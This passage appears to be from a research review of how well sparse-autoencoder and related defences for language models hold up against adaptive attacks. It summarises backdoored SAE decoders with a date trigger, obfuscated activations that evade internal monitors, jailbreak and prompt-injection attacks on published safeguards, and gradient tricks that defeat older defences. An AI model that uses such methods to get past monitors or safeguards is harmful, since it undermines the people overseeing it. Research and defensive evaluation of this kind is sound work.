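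The attacks by Li et al. do work through text, but they aim to change which SAE features activate, not to elicit harmful answers. Changing a single token was often enough. On Gemma-2-9B, only about 20–30% of the most active features were the same after an attack. Attacks aimed at switching off one chosen feature succeeded about 90% of the time. Probes on the model's own activations could still identify the general subject of the text, such as whether a request was harmful, and their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The activations must have changed somewhat, because the SAE's output changed, but they still contained the information the probes detect.

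Even replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active features, though it never switched the individual features that Li et al. tracked on or off. Everyday rewording therefore seems to change which features are most active, but disabling a particular strong feature took a deliberate search.

If an attacker can make a harmful feature read as zero while the model still represents the harmful content, clamping that feature to zero does nothing, but constant steering doesn't depend on the feature's reading. Defences that use SAE features to decide when to intervene are the most exposed. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) showed that monitors on a model's internal activations, including SAE-based ones, failed against attackers who optimised against them.

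### SAE replacement closes this route but opens another

Cui and colleagues' main finding doesn't apply to SAE replacement, which discards the reconstruction error. In their test, the features outside the clamp restored only two of 24 answers. This is limited evidence in favour of replacement, because the search could also use the error and so had little need for the features. A search confined to the features might restore more answers. Discarding the error also makes the model less capable.

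Replacement creates a different risk because everything the model passes to later layers then comes from the SAE. Many researchers download ready-made SAEs, as Saiyed and colleagues did. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed how a tampered download could change a model's behaviour. They retrained the decoder, without changing the encoder or the language model, so that the model would add an unrequested line to any program it wrote. The line printed a harmless greeting.

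With the original SAEs, the models never added the line. With the altered ones, the median success rate across layers was 92% on Gemma 3 4B and 88% on both Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Because the encoder was unchanged, the same activation still produced the same feature values. Checking which features were active would therefore have revealed nothing wrong, even though the features now affected the model differently.

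The problem was also often hard to detect from the usual quality scores. At the Gemma and Llama layers that Ahlers and colleagues checked, a standard measure of how well the SAE preserves the model's predictions changed by at most about half a percentage point. On Qwen it fell by 1 to 16 points, which a careful user could have noticed.

Clamping and steering are less exposed to this kind of tampering. If the defender computes the reconstruction error with the same altered decoder, the decoder's output cancels except along the directions of the features that the defender clamps or steers. Tampering can therefore act only through those directions, whereas with replacement it can act through every active feature.

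Ahlers and colleagues tested one harmless payload, with one training run per layer, so their results don't show how easily a tampered SAE could weaken a model's refusals. They recommend that publishers sign their SAE files and that users test the model and the SAE together, but they didn't evaluate either measure. Ordinary testing could also miss a backdoor that activates only on a cue. In a second experiment, the model was supposed to add the line only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoor was unreliable at most layers, but at one early layer of Gemma the model added the line on 98.6% of tasks dated 2024 and on none dated 2023.

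## The case that a defence counts only after a purpose-built attack has failed

Nasr and colleagues argue that no defence of a language model should be called robust until it has survived an attacker who studied it and then set out to break it. Cui and colleagues got past their clamps by editing activations, which no chatbot user can do. Most tests that used real text ran standard attacks that nobody had redesigned for the defence. Neither kind of test shows how an SAE defence would fare against a text attack designed to break it.

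### What the standard asks for

The attacker in this argument knows how the defence works and has a lot of computing power. Both assumptions are common in computer security, and cipher designers have made the first since the nineteenth century.

Nobody can try every attack, so an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it. A failed attack is therefore stronger evidence for a defence when the testers were skilled and tried hard. This is a problem when the testers also designed the defence, because they have little reason to keep attacking once the results look good.

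Nasr and colleagues think research on language models has gone backwards in how it tests defences. After many published defences for image classifiers were broken, researchers in that field came to expect attacks designed for each new defence. But papers on language models usually reuse a fixed list of old prompts or run a generic attack such as GCG on a small compute budget.

### Twelve defences against four kinds of attacker

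Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences to show how misleading such tests can be. Only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email. Three of the 12 add protective text to the prompt, three fine-tune the model on examples of attacks, four screen text with a separate detector, and two depend on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know.

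Every attack followed the same loop of proposing prompts, scoring them and using the best to propose more. The proposals came from four sources.

- GCG, in its original form.
- A language model that writes attack prompts and improves through reinforcement learning. It had the methods section of the paper on the defence, and it ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each request.
- A search in which a language model rewrites promising prompts from a growing pool, for up to 800 queries.
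- More than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, using the attack they expected to work best against each. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

The table shows the search attack's results on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark.

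| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
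| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The fixed template attack never worked on undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the search broke the same model in 75% of cases. A tester who used only the template would have given any defence added to GPT-5 Mini a perfect score.

PIGuard, one of the detectors, resisted the attack best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard running, compared with 74% without it. On GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard and Spotlighting each cut the search's success rate by more than a third. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would overcome this resistance too, but they didn't test one.

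The two jailbreak defences did worse. The reinforcement-learning attack had a success rate of 98% against RPO, which adds an optimised piece of text to the prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench. The Circuit Breakers result is more relevant to SAE defences because both methods change a model's internal representations. The attack was scored partly on the probability the model assigned to a harmful target text, which a chatbot user can't see, so it had the middle level of access.

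Other researchers had already broken Circuit Breakers in a different way. In its developers' own tests, it withstood an attack on the vectors that represent the input tokens. Schwinn and Geisler then made three changes to that attack and reached a 100% success rate on both released models, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026). A user can't type such vectors, so the reinforcement learning result is closer to a real threat. But the earlier break shows how much a result can depend on an attack's settings, since both tests used the same kind of attack.

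Attacks on MELON give some idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when it was given no information about MELON and in 95% when it was given a full description.

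People did even better. In the 29 scenarios that both the search and the competition covered, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison is a little unfair, because up to several hundred people competed against a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. But a company that puts a model on the internet also faces many attackers, so the collective figure is probably the relevant one.

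This evidence is limited because ten of the 12 defences concern prompt injection, none uses an SAE, and the results come from different benchmarks. The study gives good reason to doubt new claims of robustness, since published ones have been unreliable, but it can't show that any particular untested defence will fail.

### Why a failed GCG attack means little

Nasr and colleagues used GCG against only one defence, RPO, where it reached a 96% success rate. They consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly on text.

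Gradient-based attacks are harder on text because text doesn't allow small steps. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, and the result is still an image. In a prompt, the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to token vectors, but the attacker has to swap in a whole new token, and the effect may differ from what the gradient predicted. A low ASR from GCG may therefore mean only that the search was poor. This matters for SAE replacement, whose main tests used GCG and BEAST.

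*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compares 19 attacks on six models and shows that GCG can score low on a model that other attacks break. On Claude Sonnet 4, GCG suffixes built on other models worked for 2% of requests, while sending the plain request up to 15 times worked for 5% and a template that disguises the request worked for 60%. On GPT-4o, GCG worked for 15% and the template for 98%. The template had 36 attempts per request and GCG had 15, and a GCG search run directly on these models might have done better, but the gaps are very large.

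GCG may also optimise for the wrong target, an agreeable opening to the reply. *ECHO* (2026) points out that most later optimisers have kept some version of this target. A model can begin by agreeing and then give a useless answer, or give a harmful answer that begins some other way. *ECHO* instead ranks prompts by how harmful the whole reply is. This could matter for a defence that changes how a model phrases its answers, because an agreeable opening might then have little to do with whether the answer is harmful.

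Newer optimisers already outperform standard GCG. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) raised the success rates of several GCG-based attacks and made them faster. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to write the attack algorithms. The agents started with more than 30 published methods and repeatedly modified, tested and improved them.

| Target | Best earlier method | Best agent-written method |
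|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens text for harmful content | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, a Llama model trained to resist prompt injection | 82% | 100% |

For the first target, success meant getting the screening model to pass a harmful request as safe, which is only part of a jailbreak. Another independent run of the agents reached 75%, so the improvement wasn't a fluke. The result on Meta-SecAlign is more surprising, because the agents had developed those methods on three unrelated models, with random strings of tokens as target outputs, and had never worked on Meta-SecAlign or on prompt injection.

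The agents introduced few new ideas and mostly combined and retuned existing methods, so the older attacks must have had a lot of unused potential. An ASR from GCG at its default settings is therefore best read as a lower limit on what a white-box attacker could achieve.

*Claudini* proposes attacks of this kind as the minimum test for any new defence. That would weaken the common excuse that designing an attack for every defence takes too much expert labour. But a better optimiser is still generic if it is not tailored to how the defence works. Tests of JBShield show what an attacker gains by using that knowledge.

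### Breaking and rebuilding JBShield

Like an SAE defence, the jailbreak defence JBShield works on a model's activations. It compares them with two fixed directions to score how harmful a prompt seems and how much it resembles a jailbreak, and it raises an alarm only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B, even against versions of GCG modified to get around it, but they gave few details of the modification.

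Derya and Sunar tried again on the same model. Standard GCG failed for them too. They then changed what GCG optimises, in three ways.

| What the attack optimised | Suffixes found for 100 requests | ASR among those suffixes | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker refusal only | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Lower harmfulness score only | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Over all 100 requests, the combined attack does no better than the attack that targets the harmfulness score alone, and JBShield fails against each of them for nearly half the requests. Derya and Sunar present the combined attack as the strongest, but they calculate ASR only over the requests for which the search found a suffix. In both attacks, the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every suffix, but this didn't help, because JBShield raises an alarm only when both scores are above their thresholds.

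JBShield can also shift the activations of suspicious prompts to make the model behave more safely, much as steering does. With this turned on, the combined attack's success rate fell to 30.7%. Recalibrating JBShield with different amounts of data didn't fix the weakness, and in one case the success rate rose to 64.1%.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations align with the model's refusal direction, a direction associated with refusing, at three layers and the last five tokens. That gives a list f of 15 numbers for each prompt. RTV compares the list with those of ordinary harmless prompts and plainly harmful ones, using the Mahalanobis distance

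d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

where μ is the group's average list and Σ records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. A difference counts for more if it's unusual for the group. RTV raises an alarm when a prompt is far from both groups. A plainly harmful prompt doesn't need an alarm, because the model should refuse it anyway.

RTV caught all 164 suffix prompts it was tested on from the attack that had beaten JBShield, at a threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of ordinary prompts. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its workings. Their best attack had an ASR of 7% and needed about 13 times as many iterations as the one against JBShield. They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's aims, since weakening refusal pushes the activations away from the harmless-prompt pattern that the attacker has to imitate.

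This is much better practice than testing a new defence only on old attacks, and the result is encouraging. But the search stopped after 600 iterations, and attempts used 515 on average, so many of them reached the limit. A higher limit might not have helped much, since successful attempts took only 181 iterations on average.

More seriously, an attacker doesn't have to use suffixes. RTV caught only 58% of prompts written by PAIR, while JBShield caught 77%. Derya and Sunar don't report how many of the missed prompts drew harmful answers, so the worst-case ASR is unknown, but it could be well above 7%. They also tested only one model and didn't try attacks on the input vectors, a method Bailey, Serrano and colleagues had used to defeat other detectors that rely on Mahalanobis distance.

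### Stacking several safeguards

If every safeguard has holes, the obvious response is to use several. How much this helps depends on whether they fail on the same prompts. Suppose two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of attack prompts, and their failures have correlation ρ. The share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each lets through 20% and the failures are independent, only 4% of prompts get past both. With a correlation of 0.6, it's 13.6%.

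Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure how much safeguards differ. They attacked seven safeguards on Vicuna, each with prompts optimised against that safeguard, and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. Some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, so even two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had results that correlated at 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from that. The estimates were imprecise, though, so the safeguards may still differ considerably. The correlations also measure something different from the ρ in the formula, which describes two safeguards that see the same prompt.

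A guard model, which is a language model trained to classify harmful text, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3% under the main attack. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded against the same guard 19% of the time, about six times as often, with a thirtieth of the budget.

A probe that read the model's activations did worse. It normally scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the attack prompts because the attack had moved their scores into the range for harmless prompts. SAE-based monitors had already failed in Bailey, Serrano and colleagues' tests.

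Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that the full stack refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% they would have predicted from testing its parts separately.

Luo and Han are more positive. They tested combinations of 15 defences and found that well-chosen combinations greatly improved safety with little loss of usefulness. Their attacker sends single prompts, sees only text and has a fixed number of attempts, and they didn't redesign the attacks for each combination in their main tests. Their advice is therefore useful to a company worried about people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but their tests don't show how well the combinations would withstand an attacker who studies them.

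A defence can also change in response to attacks. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, built a system that turns each successful attack into a written rule for the model to consult later. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, using HarmBench requests.

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made attack prompts | 25.6% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
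| X-Teaming, which adapts over several turns | 50.0% | 39.9% | 7.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, which refines its prompts | 98.0% | 97.9% | 17.8% |

Llama Guard cut the successes of the ready-made prompts by two-thirds but barely reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's. The evolving defence did far better, which suggests that part of the attacker's usual advantage comes from the defence staying fixed. But both adaptive attacks are generic and do not target the rule-writing process. Le and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have compromised other self-updating agents by planting false experiences in their memory.

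### What it costs to break a deployed system

Nasr and colleagues assume more time, skill and money than most real attackers have. They accept that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attempts, and their own competition partly supports the idea that a broken defence can still make attacks less likely to succeed. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the MELON defence and 0.4% with it. Other defences had mixed effects. Spotlighting cut the success rate on Grok 4 from 10.9% to 2.7% but raised it on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 28.8% to 43.7%. PromptGuard raised the rate on most of the models tested.

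Measurements on commercial systems show that developers can make attacks much harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs experts to break safeguards before criminals do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, attributes such gains to investment in safeguards, since a model's general capability is a poor predictor of how well it resists attack. Protection also varies by type of misuse, with jailbreaks taking about five hours to find for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

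Seven hours is an obstacle to a casual user but not to a determined one. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT at the time.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, for four leading models. Jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

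That large difference matters to a buyer choosing between these models. But FAR.AI used about 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques and deliberately left out attacks that adapt to each refusal. The $14,000 figure applies only to this method, and a better one might cost less. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

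Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, show how quickly a defence that looks strong can become cheap to break. They attacked the classifiers that screen requests about biological weapons for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic's system had looked very strong because human testers had spent about 3,700 hours on an earlier version and found only one universal jailbreak. The new attack is automatic, and its only feedback is whether the classifier flagged each query. It broke Anthropic's system for $330 and OpenAI's for $210.

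Those prices don't reflect everything the attack required. The researchers spent months developing the method, used an existing human-written jailbreak to get past the models' own refusals, and sent 660,000 queries to one system and 800,000 to the other. The companies had also exempted their accounts from bans. An ordinary account would probably have been banned quickly, because the attack triggers many flags. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns across many queries as well as screening each one. A company could add such monitoring to any defence of a hosted model, including one that uses an SAE.

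A highly capable model can keep most of its ability under a complicated jailbreak, so an attacker who gets an answer may still get a good one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on multiple-choice science questions. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost only 7.7%. Under the automatic attack from Davies and colleagues, Opus 4.6 at that setting lost about 2%. The loss may be larger on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on work that required many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% under a selection of the jailbreaks.

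Making attacks take more effort is a sensible goal, and it may be the only realistic one for a company with limited resources. But testing a defence against that goal still requires a purpose-built attack, because what matters is how much effort the easiest successful attack takes. Standard GCG never got past JBShield in Derya and Sunar's experiments, so a tester who relied on it might have concluded that a successful suffix would be extremely hard to find. After they redesigned the attack, the search took an average of 40 iterations.

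## What happened to earlier sparse and autoencoder defences

The demand for purpose-built attacks comes from experience with image classifiers. Adversarial examples are images that the classifier mislabels because they have been altered, though so slightly that a person barely notices. From 2017 onwards, researchers proposed defences against them that passed images through an autoencoder, kept only a network's largest activations, or reduced an image to a few components. An SAE combines versions of all three ideas. Most of the results below are robust accuracies, meaning the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so higher is better for the defence.

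### MagNet put an autoencoder in front of the classifier

*MagNet* (Meng, 2017) is based on the idea that natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, and that adversarial examples lie outside it. An autoencoder trained to reproduce natural images should therefore move a slightly altered image back towards that region. MagNet gives the classifier this reconstruction instead of the original image. Its detectors also reject an image if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly or if the classifier's output changes a lot after reconstruction. SAE replacement also feeds reconstructions to existing layers without retraining them, but it reconstructs activations inside the model instead of input images.

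Meng tested MagNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

| What the attacker targets | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| The classifier alone | 93.7% |
| The classifier and one of eight possible autoencoders | about 81% |
| The classifier and the autoencoder in use | about 0% |

In the first row, a rejected image counts as a success for the defence. The other two rows leave out the detectors because the attack could not handle them.

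Meng reported the last result and never claimed that MagNet could withstand an attacker who knew everything about it. As a remedy, Meng proposed training eight different autoencoders and picking one at random for each image. An image built to get past one autoencoder nearly always succeeded against that one but failed against each of the others more than 90% of the time. The attacker had a one in eight chance of guessing the right autoencoder, so about 81% of attacks would fail (7/8 × 92.5%). This figure assumes that the attacker prepares for only one autoencoder at a time.

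Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own, without using the defender's. They then searched for images that would get past the detectors and fool the classifier with any of the 32 in front of it. These images beat the defender's version of MagNet 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99% of the time on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The average change to an image had to be 50% larger on CIFAR-10 and 37% larger on MNIST than without MagNet, but the changes were still small.

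MagNet was weaker than its original tests suggested, even against attackers who didn't know about it. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet was less effective against an attack that measures the size of a change by adding up the changes to all the pixels. MagNet's earlier success had depended partly on which standard attacks Meng tried.

Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a related defence that uses a different kind of network to clean up images. They ran an existing attack through the whole system and succeeded every time. On average, the cleaned-up images were further from the originals than the adversarial examples were (5.8 against 4.3 on their distance measure). The network, which removed ordinary disturbances, made these larger because the attacker had optimised the images with the network in place. The same could happen with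 an SAE, which learns to reconstruct the activations produced by ordinary text.

For defences that depend on a secret, they recommend building the attack on a copy of the defence. An attacker who doesn't know the exact parameters can still do better this way than by reusing attacks built on an undefended model. Testing an SAE defence with suffixes from the undefended model can therefore understate the risk, even when the company keeps its SAE private.

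### Keeping only the largest activations

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced ReLU throughout an image classifier with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. They set k to a fixed share of each layer's outputs, so with a share of 0.1, a layer with 1,000 outputs keeps 100. A TopK SAE also keeps only its k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero.

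Xiao and colleagues wanted to deprive attackers of useful gradients. They proved that in a wide enough layer, even a small change to the input is very likely to change which values win, which makes the output jump. Training still works because small changes to the network's weights seldom have this effect. Attackers had beaten earlier defences of this kind by replacing the part that broke the gradients with a smooth function, but Xiao and colleagues argued that this would fail here because the substitute's errors would build up from layer to layer.

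Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released version on CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range.

| Training | ReLU, original paper | k-winners-take-all, original paper | k-winners-take-all, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues give the original claim for adversarial training as 50.0%, a small difference that doesn't affect the outcome.

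They first ran a standard gradient attack for 400 steps, where the original test had used 40 at most. It found some adversarial examples, but seemingly by chance. When they plotted the attacker's loss around an image, they saw a series of plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient describes the slope of the current plateau and contains no information about the next one. Their final attack therefore averaged the gradient over many random points near the image:

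g(x) = average of ∇L(x + δ) over 20,000 random shifts δ

Averaging smooths out the jumps and reveals the overall slope. With this estimate, 100 steps were enough to reduce the accuracy to almost nothing.

The second row of the table is more worrying because adding k-winners-take-all removed the real protection that adversarial training had given with ReLU. Tramèr and colleagues explain that adversarial training needs an attack that can find the model's weak points. If a defence hides them from that attack, the model never learns to resist a better one.

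Xiao and colleagues had tested for misleading gradients by comparing gradient attacks with attacks transferred from other models, which should do better if the gradients were misleading. The transferred attacks did worse, even when they came from an independently trained copy of the network. But this result doesn't rule out misleading gradients, because the transferred attacks may have been weak too. Tramèr and colleagues point out that two copies trained from different starting points can differ greatly inside, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) adds that the original transfer test gave the attacker neither the full training data nor the chance to query the defended model.

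With ordinary training, the reported robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all networks rose from 4.2% when each layer kept 20% of its values to 13.1% when it kept 10%. The better attack reduced the sparser network to 0%, so its apparent advantage came from the weakness of the earlier attacks. Saiyed and colleagues found a similar trend with SAE replacement, where sparser codes stopped more transferred suffixes. Such a trend doesn't show by itself that a defence removes weak points.

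K-winners-take-all is only partly comparable to SAE replacement. It acts in every layer, so its jumps compound, while SAE replacement usually acts in one. It was also designed to break gradients, whereas SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations well. A single SAE should therefore hinder a gradient attack less, although SAEs are much sparser. The sparsest one that Saiyed and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-9B keeps about 0.07% of its features.

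### A sparse defence can also fail without hiding its gradients

Tramèr and colleagues also broke the robust sparse Fourier transform, a defence closer in structure to SAE replacement. It breaks an image into wave patterns, keeps only the k strongest and rebuilds the image from them for the classifier. It was designed to stop attacks that change a few pixels by any amount.

Its designers made adversarial examples for a classifier without the defence and showed that most stopped working once the defence had processed them. They claimed more than 75% accuracy on MNIST against changes to 55 pixels. This was implausible, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit.

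Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack through the complete system. It needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for a classifier with no defence. The gradients had been usable, but nobody had tried them. Saiyed and colleagues avoided this mistake by optimising their suffixes with the SAE in place.

Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen. Almost all the original papers had included attacks described as adaptive, but many of those attacks had been written to beat earlier defences, and the defence designers had reused them without asking how their own defence might fail.

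### Masked gradients and their warning signs

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can mask gradients, so that an attacker has no useful gradients for finding adversarial examples.

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, for example because an operation has jumps or because rounding errors take over.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from one run to the next because the defence contains randomness.
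- **Exploding or vanishing gradients** become too large or too small to use, usually because the defence repeats a computation many times.

Seven of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 conference relied on one of these effects. They broke six completely and one partially.

They also list behaviours that suggest masking. The last row of the table below comes from Tramèr and colleagues' criticism of attacks that stop too early, and it is a sign of an unfinished search more than of masking.

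| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A transferred or gradient-free attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker can do everything the other attacker can and also has gradients. If the extra information makes the attack worse, the gradients are probably misleading. |
| An attack with no limit on the size of the change falls short of 100% | The attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class, so a successful change always exists. |
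| A one-step attack beats one with many steps | Many small steps can reach any point that one large step can, so the longer search has probably got stuck. |
| Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | Following a useful gradient should work at least as well as guessing. |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate | Every change allowed before is still allowed, along with many new ones. |
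| More steps keep helping | The search had not finished, so the reported robustness is too high. |

One defence in Tramèr and colleagues' study combined several networks and kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half its full range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier with ten equally common classes can exceed 10% accuracy against a perfect attacker. The defence's designers saw that accuracy fell as the limit on pixel changes grew and took this as evidence against masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite because accuracy had not fallen far enough. They traced the problem to a numerically unstable calculation, removed it, and reduced accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5% at the usual small limit.

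A defence that shows none of the signs may still be weak. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case, and k-winners-take-all passed its designers' transfer test. But the checks have some value. The designers of a leading form of adversarial training ran all the tests on the list, and the defence's robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 held up in the re-evaluation.

Athalye and colleagues' way around shattered gradients is well suited to use against an SAE. Many defences process the input with a function g that changes it only a little, so g(x) ≈ x. An SAE trained to give ĥ ≈ h is such a function. The attacker runs the defence normally to compute the output, but computes the gradient as if g did nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong but often good enough when the attacker takes many steps.

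Leaving the SAE out of the gradient would have let the stalled attacker in the earlier two-dimensional example succeed, because the search would have pushed the second coordinate past the threshold. In the other version, where no reconstruction came close enough to the harmful point, the same search would still fail. That failure would be much better evidence of a real barrier, because the missing gradient could no longer explain it.

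### When sparsity gives a guarantee

There is also mathematical support for the idea that sparse codes can resist attack. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, studied a system that turns an input x into a sparse code and applies a linear classifier to the code. The encoder finds the code z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns Dᵢ of the dictionary D are the feature directions. This resembles the training objective of a basic SAE. But an SAE's encoder computes its code in one pass, while this encoder solves a new minimisation problem for every input.

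The guarantee depends on how close the inactive features are to becoming active. At the solution, let r = x − Dz be the part of the input that the code leaves out. An active feature has |Dᵢ · r| = λ, and an inactive one normally has a smaller value, so λ − |Dᵢ · r| is the feature's distance from becoming active. Sulam and colleagues sort these distances from smallest to largest and call the (s + 1)th the encoder gap, where s is a number the analyst chooses.

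In an invented example, λ = 1 and two features are active. Three inactive features have values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, so the sorted distances are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7. With s = 2, the gap is 0.1. With s = 3, it is 0.5, because the analysis allows for one extra feature to switch on.

Sulam and colleagues prove that the label can't change if the gap is large enough compared with the attacker's allowed change, the classifier's margin and the overlap between features. The proof covers every attack within the allowed change, including ones not yet invented, so masked gradients can't produce a false result. Sulam and colleagues also show that such systems generalise from training data to new data under attack if the gap is more than twice the allowed change. Raising λ widens the gap but can make the classifier less accurate, and raising s makes the condition on overlapping features harder to meet.

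They measured positive gaps on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the condition isn't just theoretical. It is harder to meet with many overlapping features. One of their examples guarantees a gap for inputs with k active features if

k < ⅓(1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest overlap between any two feature directions. For the 11 active features in the sparsest Gemma SAE, μ would have to be below about 0.03. A trained SAE with thousands more features than dimensions is unlikely to meet this, because a single pair of similar features would break the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that an SAE is vulnerable.

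The guarantee doesn't transfer to SAE defences as they stand. It covers a linear classifier applied directly to the code, while SAE replacement decodes the features and passes them through many more layers. It also holds only when there is a limit on how far the attacker can move the input. A jailbreak suffix has no such limit, and Li et al. found that changing one token was often enough to replace most of an SAE's strongest features. Still, the theory suggests it would be useful to measure how far the inactive features are from their thresholds and compare that with how far a suffix can move them.

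### MeanSparse and the missing adaptive test

MeanSparse is a more recent and more successful sparse defence. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start with an image classifier that has already had adversarial training and freeze its weights. Before each activation function, they add a step that removes small variations. If a value a lies close to the average μ for its channel, the step replaces it with the average:

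a → μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and otherwise a stays the same

Here σ is the channel's standard deviation and α sets how much to block. The reasoning is that small variations around the average contain little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them.

Amini and colleagues applied this to the leading models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. They used AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

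| Dataset | Robust accuracy before | With MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% |

These were records at the time, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The gains are modest, at 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points, so nearly all the robustness comes from the adversarial training. This result is much more believable than the claims for MagNet.

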